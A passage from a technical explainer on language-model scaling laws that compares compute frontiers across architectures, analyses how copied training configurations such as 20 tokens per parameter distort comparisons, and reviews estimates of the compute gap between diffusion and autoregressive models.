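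Schwethelm and colleagues then trained an ordinary and a four-pass model with about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 20 times the largest budget in the grid. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of the earlier gaps, but at this lower loss a gap of that size corresponds to more compute than it did in the grid. The result shows that the disadvantage persists at larger scale. It does not measure the distance between the frontiers, because the two models had the same width and token count, and the looped family does best with wider models.

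### Comparing frontiers instead of coefficients

The same study shows why the fitted coefficients of two families shouldn't be compared one by one. Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the standard loss formula separately to each architecture.

| Passes | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 0.251 | 150 | 0.267 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 33 | 0.216 | 910 | 0.365 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.191 | 1,300 | 0.388 | 1.56 |
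| 8 | 41 | 0.235 | 780 | 0.362 | 1.69 |

At 400 million parameters, the four-pass models lose more from limited size than the ordinary ones, about 0.52 nats compared with 0.40, even though their A is much smaller. A is the size term for a hypothetical model with one parameter, and the size term at realistic sizes also depends on α. The coefficients also show no steady pattern as the number of passes rises, whereas the frontier gets worse each time that number doubles.

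Part of the problem is that N means something different in each fit. If a researcher counted every model in Y as having twice as many parameters, A would rise by 27%, but the lowest loss at each compute budget would stay the same.

The coefficients can also partly offset one another, and each fit covers a different region of model sizes and token counts. In the analysis MIT EECS describes, three of the five coefficients explained nearly all the variation between families. The frontier is more stable than the individual coefficients because it depends on their combined effect near the best configurations, where the experiments have runs.

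Schwethelm and colleagues also fitted all 116 runs with one formula:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β.

Here N_once counts the parameters used once per token, N_rec counts those in the shared block, and r is the number of passes through that block. The exponent φ measures how much capacity each extra pass adds, which is none if φ = 0 and as much as a pass through new layers if φ = 1. The fit gives φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes therefore make the shared block equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size, but take four times the compute of a single pass.

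Because the architectures share E, α and β in this formula, φ can be compared between looped designs, unlike the separate coefficients, but it doesn't rank their frontiers. In one experiment, Schwethelm and colleagues skipped the backward calculation for the earlier passes, which saved about 30% of the training compute per token, and used the savings to train on more tokens. Each pass became less useful, and φ dropped from 0.45 to 0.38, but the loss at equal compute still fell substantially. In another experiment, adding parallel paths that carry information between passes also lowered the loss, but φ rose to 0.65.

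### When frontiers cross

When E or γ differs between families, the compute multiple depends on where it is read. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives the general definition, which is to solve each fitted frontier for the compute needed to reach a loss ℓ and divide the results. For the frontiers used here, with each family's own coefficients, that compute is

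C(ℓ) = 6·[K/(ℓ − E)]^(1/γ).

The frontiers cross at the compute budget where the ratio equals 1, and a different family is better on each side of it. A small difference in γ has a larger effect over a wide range of compute. Suppose that X and a rival had equal losses at 10²¹ FLOPs and the same E, but the rival had a γ of 0.188 instead of 0.178. To match the rival's loss at 10²⁴ FLOPs, X would need about 1.5 times as much compute.

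If two families differ in E, the one with the lower floor reaches a lower loss at a large enough budget, whatever the other parameters are. The floor is also hard to estimate from runs whose loss is well above it, so fitting E separately for each family can produce a false crossing. Suppose an experimenter measures Y between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and estimates its floor 0.03 nats too high, an error equal to the standard error of E in the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. A curve with this floor can match Y exactly at both ends of the range and differ by no more than 0.005 nats in between. Extended to larger budgets, it crosses the frontier of X at about 10²³ FLOPs, although the true frontiers never meet. With a floor 0.03 nats too low, the fitted compute multiple at 10²⁵ FLOPs would be about 3.8 instead of 1.25.

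Fixing one floor for both families prevents this error but can hide a real crossing. If Y's floor were 0.03 nats higher than X's, a curve fitted to Y with X's floor would match the measured range almost as well but never cross X's curve. A common floor makes some sense when both families predict the same text, since the best possible prediction does not depend on the model. But the fitted E also absorbs limits of the architecture and training recipe, which can differ between families.

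### Looped models that share stored information

A recent comparison of looped models shows how much a conclusion can depend on fitted floors. A transformer generating text stores keys and values computed from earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them. A looped transformer usually stores a separate set for each pass. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called TALA, which derives one compact vector from each token's initial representation, shares it across all layers and passes, and adds a smaller vector for each layer on each pass.

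One study compared TALA with an ordinary looped transformer and two designs that compress the stored information in other ways. Of these two, LT-MLA keeps separate compressed information for each pass, and the other reuses the information from the first pass. Each architecture had 23 runs at four compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and TALA had the lowest loss at every budget. Based on the fitted frontiers, TALA would need 57.2% less compute than the ordinary looped model to reach a loss of 2.65 nats, 23.7% less than LT-MLA, and 32.2% less than the design that reuses the first pass. Equivalently, those three models would need 2.34, 1.31 and 1.48 times as much compute as TALA.

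The first figure is the least reliable. The best ordinary looped model reached a loss of only 2.674 nats, so the comparison at 2.65 extrapolates the curve beyond the data. The curve's fitted β was also 1.2, the highest value the search allowed. At the largest budget, the curve predicts about 2.694 nats, 0.02 higher than the measured loss.

Interpolating between the measured losses gives a check that doesn't depend on the fitted curves. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does this to compare training algorithms, joining the best losses at neighbouring budgets with straight lines. TALA's measured losses are 2.760 nats at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 2.591 at 10²⁰. Interpolating on a log scale of compute, TALA reaches 2.674 nats at about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the ordinary looped model needs 1.8 times as much compute to match it. On a linear scale the ratio is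 1.5, because a straight line overstates the loss of a curve that flattens out. The log scale follows the curve more closely, which matters when the budgets are this far apart.

Zheng and colleagues also report that TALA trained 1.92 times as efficiently as the ordinary looped model. That figure compares two fixed-depth training runs at the same training loss, so it does not measure the distance between frontiers either.

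The fitted compute multiples change with the target loss as follows.

| Target loss | LT-MLA relative to TALA | Ordinary looped model relative to TALA |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.53 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 1.9 |
| 2.65 | 1.31 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.28 | 4.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.40 | about 360 |
| 2.2 | 1.75 | never reached |

The values in the last column are enormous because the fitted floor is 2.264 nats for the ordinary looped model and 1.956 for TALA. They are little guide to how the models would perform. The middle column is more informative. TALA's advantage over LT-MLA shrinks throughout the measured range and starts to grow again only below 2.5 nats, a loss neither design reached in these experiments.

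Zheng and colleagues predict that the frontiers will not cross. This prediction depends on the floors, because TALA's excess loss falls more slowly with compute than that of any other design. One can test it by giving TALA and LT-MLA a common floor of 2.0 nats and drawing new curves through their fitted losses at the smallest and largest budgets. Between those budgets, the new curves stay within 0.003 nats of the original ones, but when extrapolated they cross near 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The experiments support TALA's advantage up to 10²⁰ FLOPs but cannot show whether it continues at budgets hundreds of times larger.

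### Bytes and subwords

A model that reads raw bytes instead of subwords (the pieces a tokenizer produces) avoids a fixed vocabulary, but its input sequences are several times longer. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword transformers of many sizes at a series of fixed compute budgets. They measured loss in bits per byte and replaced N in the loss formula with training compute per token.

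Their byte models used two techniques that the main subword models did not. For the first 30% of training, the byte models read and predicted tokens in groups of four, so they trained on 1.9 times as much text overall in the same number of steps. They also received learned vectors for short runs of neighbouring bytes. When each family's best models were compared at equal parameter counts, the byte models had lower losses, but the subword models had lower losses at equal compute. A byte model performs more computation per parameter on the same text, so a comparison at equal parameters allows it more compute.

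Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained subword models with both techniques. Their published coefficients give the following frontiers, in bits per byte.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Subword, plain | Subword, both techniques | Byte, both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.070 | 1.056 | 1.121 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.981 | 0.969 | 1.003 |
| 10²¹ | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.930 |
| 10²² | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.885 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, byte models that use the techniques need about 2.5 times the compute of plain subword models to reach the same loss. At 10²⁰ they need about twice as much, and the fitted curves cross near 10²¹. The crossing moves to about 6 × 10²¹ if both families use the techniques, and the curves never cross if neither does. Because the forecast changes this much with the training recipe, it is weak evidence that byte models will overtake subword models at a particular budget.

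The fitted floors are again partly responsible. The floor is 0.815 bits per byte for the byte models with both techniques, 0.859 for the plain subword models and 0.874 for the plain byte models, all on the same text. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that splitting a text in different reversible ways does not change its total information, so an ideal predictor would score the same with bytes as with subwords. The differences in fitted floors must therefore come from the models, their training or the fit. The narrowing gap at smaller budgets is better evidence for the byte models than the crossing.

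### Loss against compute or against model size

Two frontiers can also appear in the wrong order if the plot uses the wrong horizontal axis. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (Lee, Biloki and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and looped transformers, each with standard or mixture-of-experts layers. The looped models sent each token through eight layers twice, while the ordinary models used 16 different layers. In the looped mixture-of-experts models, the router often sent tokens to different experts on the second pass, so the same layer could perform a different calculation.

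Lee and colleagues found the best ordinary transformer and the best looped mixture-of-experts model at each of four compute budgets from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then fitted a power law to loss against model size for each family. The slopes were almost equal, with exponents of 0.076 for the transformers and 0.077 for the looped models. They concluded from the positions of the lines that the looped models scale better, but because the slopes are nearly equal, the advantage is roughly constant rather than growing with scale.

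The losses at equal compute do not show that advantage. Lee and colleagues report that the best models at 10¹⁸ FLOPs had a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, of 34.8 for the ordinary transformer, 35.9 for the looped mixture-of-experts model and 36.2 for the looped model with standard layers. The looped mixture-of-experts model's loss was therefore about 0.03 nats higher than the ordinary transformer's.

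The difference in axes can explain the reversal. The best looped mixture-of-experts model used about 167 million parameters per token, counting each repeated use, while the best ordinary transformer used 246 million. According to the fitted slope, a compute-optimal ordinary transformer with 167 million parameters would have a loss of about 3.66 nats, higher than the looped model's 3.58. The looped model therefore looks better on a plot of loss against model size, but that smaller transformer would also have used less training compute.

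## What a copied configuration costs

Fitting a frontier takes dozens of training runs, so researchers often copy a configuration from an earlier study, such as a token count or a ratio of tokens to parameters. A copied configuration usually differs from a family's own optimum, so the family reaches a higher loss than it could with the same compute. When two families share a copied configuration, it is rarely equally far from both optima, and the comparison can favor the family that would do worse if each used its own optimal configuration.

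### The 300-billion-token habit

In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other developers trained larger models on about as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to GPT-3's training setup and to the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to use most new compute for larger models. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' list of the largest models of the time. The last two columns are calculated as if every model belonged to family X. They show the best size for the same compute and the compute penalty, which is the compute used divided by the compute the family would need on its frontier to reach the same loss.

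| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the same compute | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 35 billion | 1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 53 billion | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 53 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 67 billion | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 89 billion | 2.9 |
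| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 73 billion | 1.0 |

The penalties are rough, because these models differed in data and design and their compute budgets were far larger than those of the runs used to fit family X, but the pattern is fairly clear. For family X, 300 billion tokens are compute-optimal for a model with about 15 billion parameters, and the further a model exceeds that size, the more compute it wastes. Megatron-Turing NLG used 70% more compute than Gopher, yet family X's formula predicts a loss of 1.995 nats for its configuration and 2.000 for Gopher's.

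### Gopher against Chinchilla

To test the habit directly, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That size was at the top of the range they had estimated for Gopher's compute budget. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. Chinchilla also used a higher peak learning rate and half the batch size, instead of the settings chosen for Gopher, which is four times larger.

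| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Its average accuracy was also higher than the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023.

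Gopher and Chinchilla used only roughly equal compute. By the 6ND rule, Gopher took 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs and Chinchilla 5.88 × 10²³, or 17% more. Hoffmann and colleagues use 5.76 × 10²³ for Gopher and mention that a different count gives 6.3 × 10²³, which would make Gopher's budget the larger one. The discrepancy matters little, since 17% more compute lowers family X's loss by only 0.004 nats at this scale.

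Other differences between Gopher and Chinchilla matter more. Gopher's training used the optimiser Adam, while Chinchilla's used a variant, AdamW, and kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters. In tests on smaller models, switching to AdamW lowered the loss, both alone and combined with the higher-precision copy. Chinchilla also had a slightly different tokenizer and data mix, with 30% of its training text from books instead of 27%, and 45% from the main web collection instead of 48%.

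Family X's formula predicts a loss of 1.974 nats for Chinchilla's configuration, 1.3% below its prediction for Gopher's. On 19 text collections from the Pile, a public dataset, Chinchilla needed 2.7% to 16.5% fewer bits per byte than Gopher. Losses on different text are not strictly comparable, but every measured gain is at least twice the predicted one. The new optimiser probably accounts for some of the excess, and the formula may understate the effect of the configuration so far from its data. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include test passages. The largest gain was on old books from Project Gutenberg. The experiment is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but the two runs differ in several ways, so we can't tell from them how much compute the size alone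 wasted.

### Deriving the penalty

The loss formula can isolate the effect of size. Let N* be a family's best size for a given budget and let x = ln(N/N*), so that x is zero at the optimum. At fixed compute, making the model e^x times larger multiplies the size term by e^(−αx). It also cuts the tokens by the same factor, which multiplies the training term by e^(βx). At the optimum the two terms make up shares β/(α+β) and α/(α+β) of the excess loss, so the excess grows by the factor

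r = [β·e^(−αx) + α·e^(βx)]/(α+β).

For small x, each exponential is about 1 plus its exponent plus half the square of its exponent. The linear parts cancel, as they must at a minimum, and the squares leave

r ≈ 1 + ½αβx².

To turn this into compute, recall that excess loss on the frontier falls as C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β). The penalty is therefore r^(1/γ), and since ln(1 + u) is close to u when u is small,

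compute penalty ≈ exp(½(α+β)x²).

The approximation depends only on the two exponents and the relative error in size, not on A, B, E or the budget. A size that is wrong by a factor of two therefore wastes the same share of a small budget as of a large one. The table compares the approximation with the exact values for family X.

| Size wrong by a factor of | Approximate penalty | Exact, model too small | Exact, model too large |
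|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

A copied configuration that is off from the optimum by a factor of two wastes little compute. One that is off by a factor of four about doubles the compute needed, and the waste rises steeply beyond that. The approximation is good up to a factor of about four and then overstates the waste.

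We can check the approximation with Gopher's configuration. At 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs, family X reaches its lowest loss, 1.978 nats, with 67 billion parameters and 1.25 trillion tokens. (The best size of 72 billion given earlier was for the larger estimate of Gopher's compute.) With Gopher's 280 billion parameters, the excess loss is 0.182 nats instead of 0.161, or 1.133 times as much. Raising 1.133 to the power 1/γ, which is 5.6, gives a compute factor of 2.0, close to the approximation's 2.1.

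Czech and colleagues measure the same waste as "deadweight compute loss", a term they adapted from economics. It is C − C_eq, where C_eq is the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best configuration. As a share of the budget, it equals one minus the inverse of the compute penalty, so Gopher's penalty of 2.0 is a deadweight loss of 50%. They calculate a deadweight loss of 6.5% for Llama 3, equivalent to a penalty of 1.07, from the 60% overestimate of its best token count. Family X's exponents would give 7.6% for an error of that size, which is close given that Llama 3 has its own loss surface.

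A family's own frontier can also be wrong if the fit is poor. When Czech and colleagues fitted parabolas to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues and extrapolated to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, the deadweight loss was 37.9%. It fell to 12.5% after they removed unsuitable runs. With family X's exponents, a loss of 37.9% corresponds to a model size wrong by a factor of about 3.2, and 12.5% to a factor of about 1.8, so the unfiltered fit was almost as bad as Gopher's copied token count.

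Researchers more often copy a ratio than a size. Write R for tokens per parameter and R* for its best value. At fixed compute, N is proportional to 1/√R, so an error in the ratio causes only the square root of that error in size, and

compute penalty ≈ exp(⅛(α+β)·ln²(R/R*)).

For family X, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two requires about 4% more compute, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten requires almost 60% more.

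### How a shared configuration reverses a ranking

To match family X, family Y needs a fifth as many parameters and four times as many tokens. At Gopher's budget of 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs, Y does best with 15 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens, reaching a loss of 1.972 nats, which is 0.006 below X's best. The next table compares the two families at the same configurations, all at this budget.

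| Parameters in both | Tokens in both | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Penalty of X | Penalty of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.000 | 2.065 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 67 billion | 1.25 trillion | 1.978 | 1.995 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 40 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.981 | 1.981 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 billion | 5.6 trillion | 2.001 | 1.972 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A shared configuration favours the family whose optimum is closer to it. With Gopher's configuration, Y's loss is 0.066 nats higher than X's. When each family uses its own best configuration, Y's loss is lower than X's, by about a tenth of that amount. Gopher's configuration is 4 times the optimal size for X and 18 times the optimal size for Y.

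The distortion has a simple form when the frontiers are parallel. If an experimenter takes both losses for frontier losses and converts them into a compute multiple, the result is

apparent multiple = true multiple × (penalty of X / penalty of Y).

X actually needs 1.25 times as much compute as Y. With Gopher's configuration, the formula gives 1.25 × 2.0/14, or about 0.18, so Y appears to need 5.6 times as much compute as X. The ranking is correct only if Y's penalty is less than 1.25 times X's, which at this budget requires a shared size below 40 billion parameters. A size near 32 billion, equally far from both optima, would give almost exactly the right multiple. But finding that size requires knowing both optima, and an experimenter who knows them doesn't need a shared size.

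Repeating the comparison at more budgets does not expose the error if every run uses the same ratio. Suppose an experimenter trains both families at 20 tokens per parameter from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. X then always uses at most 1% more compute than it needs to reach its loss, while Y's models are always four to five times too large. Y appears to need 1.9 times X's compute at the bottom of the range and 1.7 times at the top. Both loss curves are smooth and the gap between them is steady, but the families are in the wrong order at every budget.

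### Twenty tokens per parameter

After Chinchilla, researchers switched from copying 300 billion tokens to copying a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio comes from the envelope estimate of Hoffmann and colleagues, which assigns 8 billion tokens to a model with 400 million parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens to a model with 1 trillion parameters. For family X, the rule never requires more than about 0.5% extra compute between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOPs. This is expected, because family X describes the same experiments that produced the ratio. A harder test is whether the ratio holds for other data and other families.

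An early test on public data supported it. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, tried different ratios on the Pile, found that about 20 used compute best, and trained seven models at that ratio, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the frontier

L = (C/5.984 × 10²²)^−0.0737 + 0.5066

and compared it with Pythia, a family whose models all received 299.9 billion tokens of the same dataset. Pythia has the old token count, but its models are small enough that the count is too high for most of them. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters has 107 tokens per parameter, and its loss is 1.8% above the fitted frontier. The one with 12 billion has 25 tokens per parameter and is 0.3% above. Solving the frontier formula for compute turns these gaps into penalties of about 1.4 and 1.08, though the smaller one is within the noise, because repeated runs differ in loss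 by about 0.35%. Every Pythia model in this comparison lies above 20 tokens per parameter, so it shows the cost of a higher ratio and can't tell whether a lower one would have been better still.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which compares ways of filtering web text, did find a lower ratio. For each of 11 datasets, it trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. The best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, and it didn't clearly vary with compute or filtering method. Even so, for its tests at a single size, the study cited the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and trained models of 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens.

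That choice was harmless. With family X's exponents, training at 20 tokens per parameter when the optimum is 10 to 12 takes 2% to 4% more compute. All the datasets also had similar optima, so the penalty nearly cancels when they are compared. By contrast, the new filtering method cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 compared with the best existing filters. The disagreement between 11 and 20 could easily come from a small difference in data, tokenizer or training settings, because at 10²¹ FLOPs family X's loss at the two ratios would differ by only about 0.003 nats.

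Models that read molecules written as text are a harder case. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) fitted a loss surface to models with 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters. The best model size grew as C^0.69 and the best token count as C^0.31, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell rapidly as compute grew. The last column of the table below gives the model size under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

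| Compute (FLOPs) | Best parameters | Best tokens | Best tokens per parameter | Parameters at a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 million | 200 million | 80 | 5 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 12 million | 420 million | 35 | 16 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 55 million | 910 million | 17 | 50 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 10 | 91 million |
| 10¹⁹ | 700 million | 2.4 billion | 3.4 | 290 million |

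Balaji and colleagues train every model at 20 tokens per parameter. This rule makes the smallest model twice the optimal size and the largest 2.4 times too small, but they still call the results compute-optimal because the loss stays within 1% of the fitted optimum at every budget.

A 1% tolerance is loose because it applies to the total loss, most of which is irreducible. For family X near 2.0 nats, a loss 1% too high is equivalent to wasting 44% of the compute, a penalty of 1.8. The chemical models' loss is even less sensitive to compute. Going from 157 million to 300 million parameters at a fixed ratio took 3.7 times the compute and lowered their loss by only 1.1%, from 46.0 to 45.5 bits per molecule. At that scale, a configuration with a loss within 1% of the best could still use three times as much compute as necessary. The real penalty is probably much smaller, since the penalty for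 family X would be about 30% if model size were off by a factor of 2.4, but the 1% figure alone isn't enough to show that.

The drift is also uncertain. The fit uses five budgets with three model sizes near each optimum, and the 68% interval for the exponent runs from 0.59 to 0.76. If the trend continued, though, the rule would become much less accurate at larger budgets, because a fixed ratio makes model size grow as C^0.5 while the optimal size grows as C^0.69. Another hundredfold increase in compute would increase the error in model size from a factor of 2.4 to almost 6.

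In the same study, Balaji and colleagues reused the decoder-only configuration for encoder–decoder models, with equal parameters and tokens. Only the decoder, which has half the parameters, processes the molecule, so training these models takes half the compute. The encoder–decoder models were slightly better at 32 million parameters (47.6 bits per molecule against 48.1) but 1.1 to 1.8 bits worse from 157 million upwards. Unequal compute does not explain the gap at larger sizes, because doubling the compute of a decoder-only model at that scale gains only about 0.3 bits. A poor configuration might explain part of it. The researchers fitted the best sizes only for the decoder-only family, so the distance between the two frontiers remains unknown.

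### When copying is harmless

Copying the ratio is safe for a single family if the true optimum is within a factor of two or so, since the compute penalty is then around 4%. A comparison between two families depends on the ratio of their penalties, measured against the compute multiple that the experiment is meant to detect. Even large penalties do no harm if they are equal, but a small penalty that affects only one family can change the result when the true difference is also small.

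By this standard, the rule of 20 is reasonable for comparing two filtered versions of the same web text, or two optimisers that leave the best size unchanged. It is a poor choice when a new design changes how much a parameter or a token contributes. Looped models, for example, reuse parameters, and the image diffusion models of Chickering and colleagues did best at about 200 tokens per parameter. With family X's exponents, training a family whose best ratio is 200 at a ratio of 20 would make it appear to need almost 60% more compute than it does.

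An experimenter can sometimes check a copied size without a full grid, by training the new family at that size, at a quarter of it and at four times it, all with the same compute and with the learning rate tuned for each. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, family X does best with about 850 million parameters, and a model four times larger or smaller has a loss about 0.09 nats higher, which is well above the usual noise between runs. If the losses of both outer models are higher by a similar margin, the copied size is close to the optimum. If the copied size and the smaller one have about the same loss, the optimum is between them, at about half the copied size. If the smaller model has a clearly lower loss, the copied size is at least two or three times too large, and the family needs a proper fit. The three runs take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total.

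### Comparing released model families

Using published models saves work because their sizes, token counts and test results are already available, but few of them lie on their family's frontier. Developers deliberately train many models on more tokens than is compute-optimal for their size, mainly because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Before training their own model family, Celerity, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling with Collapse* that training at 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would give the same loss with 62% fewer parameters and 67% more compute. On Family X's isoloss curve, a model of that size needs 69% more compute. The curve steepens near its minimum size, so further increases in compute remove few parameters. Bergsma and colleagues estimated that doubling the compute again would remove only about another 11% of the parameters.

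A penalty of 1.67 is larger than most of the architectural differences discussed so far, so comparing a family at 234 tokens per parameter with one at 20 would mostly measure the difference in training length. The choice of axis can make this worse, as it does for the models that Dey and colleagues tested.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss on the Pile | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
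|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 46.2% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 107 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 6.7 billion | 20 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.704 | 51.2% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 billion | 20 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.572 | 57.0% |

At about 2.7 billion parameters, Pythia performs much better than Cerebras-GPT, but it used more than five times the compute. At about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, Cerebras-GPT's loss is 0.016 nats lower, and the two are level on accuracy. Near 12 billion parameters, both families are close to 20 tokens per parameter, and the gap between them nearly disappears whether they are compared by size or by compute.

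Training every size on the same number of tokens also distorts the apparent rate of improvement. Bergsma and colleagues note that in public families the ratio of tokens to parameters often falls as models get larger. If every size in family X were trained on 300 billion tokens, the penalty would fall from 1.8 at 1 billion parameters to almost exactly 1 at 12 billion. The family's excess loss would seem to fall as C^−0.22 over that range, although the true exponent is 0.18. A reader could conclude that the family scales unusually well, but the apparent exponent is higher only because the small models are much further from the frontier than the large ones.

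Celerity avoids this by training in bands of 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter, each with models from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Within a band, the penalty is nearly constant as long as the best ratio doesn't drift, so the band runs parallel to the frontier and its slope is reliable. Extending a band to smaller models also takes little compute, because a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the tokens and so a hundredth of the compute.

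The training compute of a released model may be uncertain. If a developer publishes only a rounded token count, a 10% error in tokens causes a 10% error in compute, which is a large part of a 25% difference between families. Bergsma and colleagues add that developers usually make small models for practical use by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. For these models, the 6ND rule leaves out the larger model's compute.

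Differences in training data are a greater obstacle to comparing the architectures of released families. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best filtering cut the compute needed for a given benchmark accuracy by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text, with the architecture unchanged. According to Bergsma and colleagues, most developers also add text related to common benchmarks late in training, which raises accuracy without changing the design. Comparing loss instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile had a higher loss on the Pile's test text than the originals but slightly higher average accuracy, so the ranking of even two versions of one family depends on the measure. A comparison of released families can help someone choose which model to use, but it isn't enough to show that the better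 family's advantage comes from its architecture.

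## The disputed compute gap between diffusion and autoregressive language models

Diffusion language models need more training compute than autoregressive ones to reach the same loss, but published estimates range from 3 to 64 times as much. Part of this spread comes from improvements in diffusion models, and the rest from differences in how researchers counted compute and measured loss and the distance between the two frontiers.

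### Why the usual loss is an upper bound

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with every token hidden. At each step, the network uses all the visible tokens, on both sides of each gap, to predict the hidden ones. The sampler fills in some of them and repeats until none are left. Training draws a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token of a real text with probability t, and teaches the network to restore the hidden tokens. The usual loss sums the negative log-probabilities of the hidden tokens and divides by t to compensate for lightly masked texts having fewer tokens to predict. Averaged over t, this equals the model's average loss when it reveals tokens one at a time in a random order, which is an upper bound on the true loss. For example, if a model gives a two-token text a probability of 0.4 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the text's probability is the average, 0.25.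 That corresponds to a loss of 1.39 nats, but the average of the two orders' losses is 1.61 nats.

### Estimates up to May 2026

The figure of 64 comes from Gulrajani and Hashimoto's *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023). Their model, Plaid, used continuous diffusion, which turns each token into a list of numbers, adds random noise to the numbers and learns to remove it. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often cite the figure as proof that continuous diffusion scales badly, although Gulrajani and Hashimoto's setup differed from the one used for the later estimates for masked diffusion.

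The best-known of those is from Nie and colleagues' *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2025). They drew isoFLOP curves for masked diffusion and autoregressive transformers trained on SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, and found that masked diffusion needed 16 times the compute to reach the same loss. Both families' losses fell roughly as compute to the power −0.06. Because this exponent is so small, a compute multiple of 16 corresponds to a loss 19% higher at equal compute, and a 1% error in one family's loss changes the multiple by about 17%.

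Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) criticized this method in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*. Nie and colleagues had used one learning rate and one batch size for every run, and had fitted a power law with no irreducible loss. Von Rütte's team instead tuned both settings in 510 runs with models of 25 million to 570 million parameters. They compared masking with uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, and with three mixtures of the two. Uniform diffusion had a loss 3.2% higher than masked diffusion at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 1.7% higher at 10²¹. Given their exponent for uniform diffusion, these gaps imply that it needed about 1.8 times the compute to match masked diffusion's loss at the smaller budget and 1.4 times at the larger one.

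They trained no autoregressive models, so their experiments don't measure how much compute diffusion needs relative to autoregression. They observe that their largest model, with 10 billion parameters and 10²² training FLOPs, falls on the published trend for DeepSeek's autoregressive models, and conclude that diffusion may be competitive at scale. This is weak evidence because the two sets of models used different text and tokenizers, and because the diffusion loss included texts whose opening was left free of noise, which makes the rest easier to predict.

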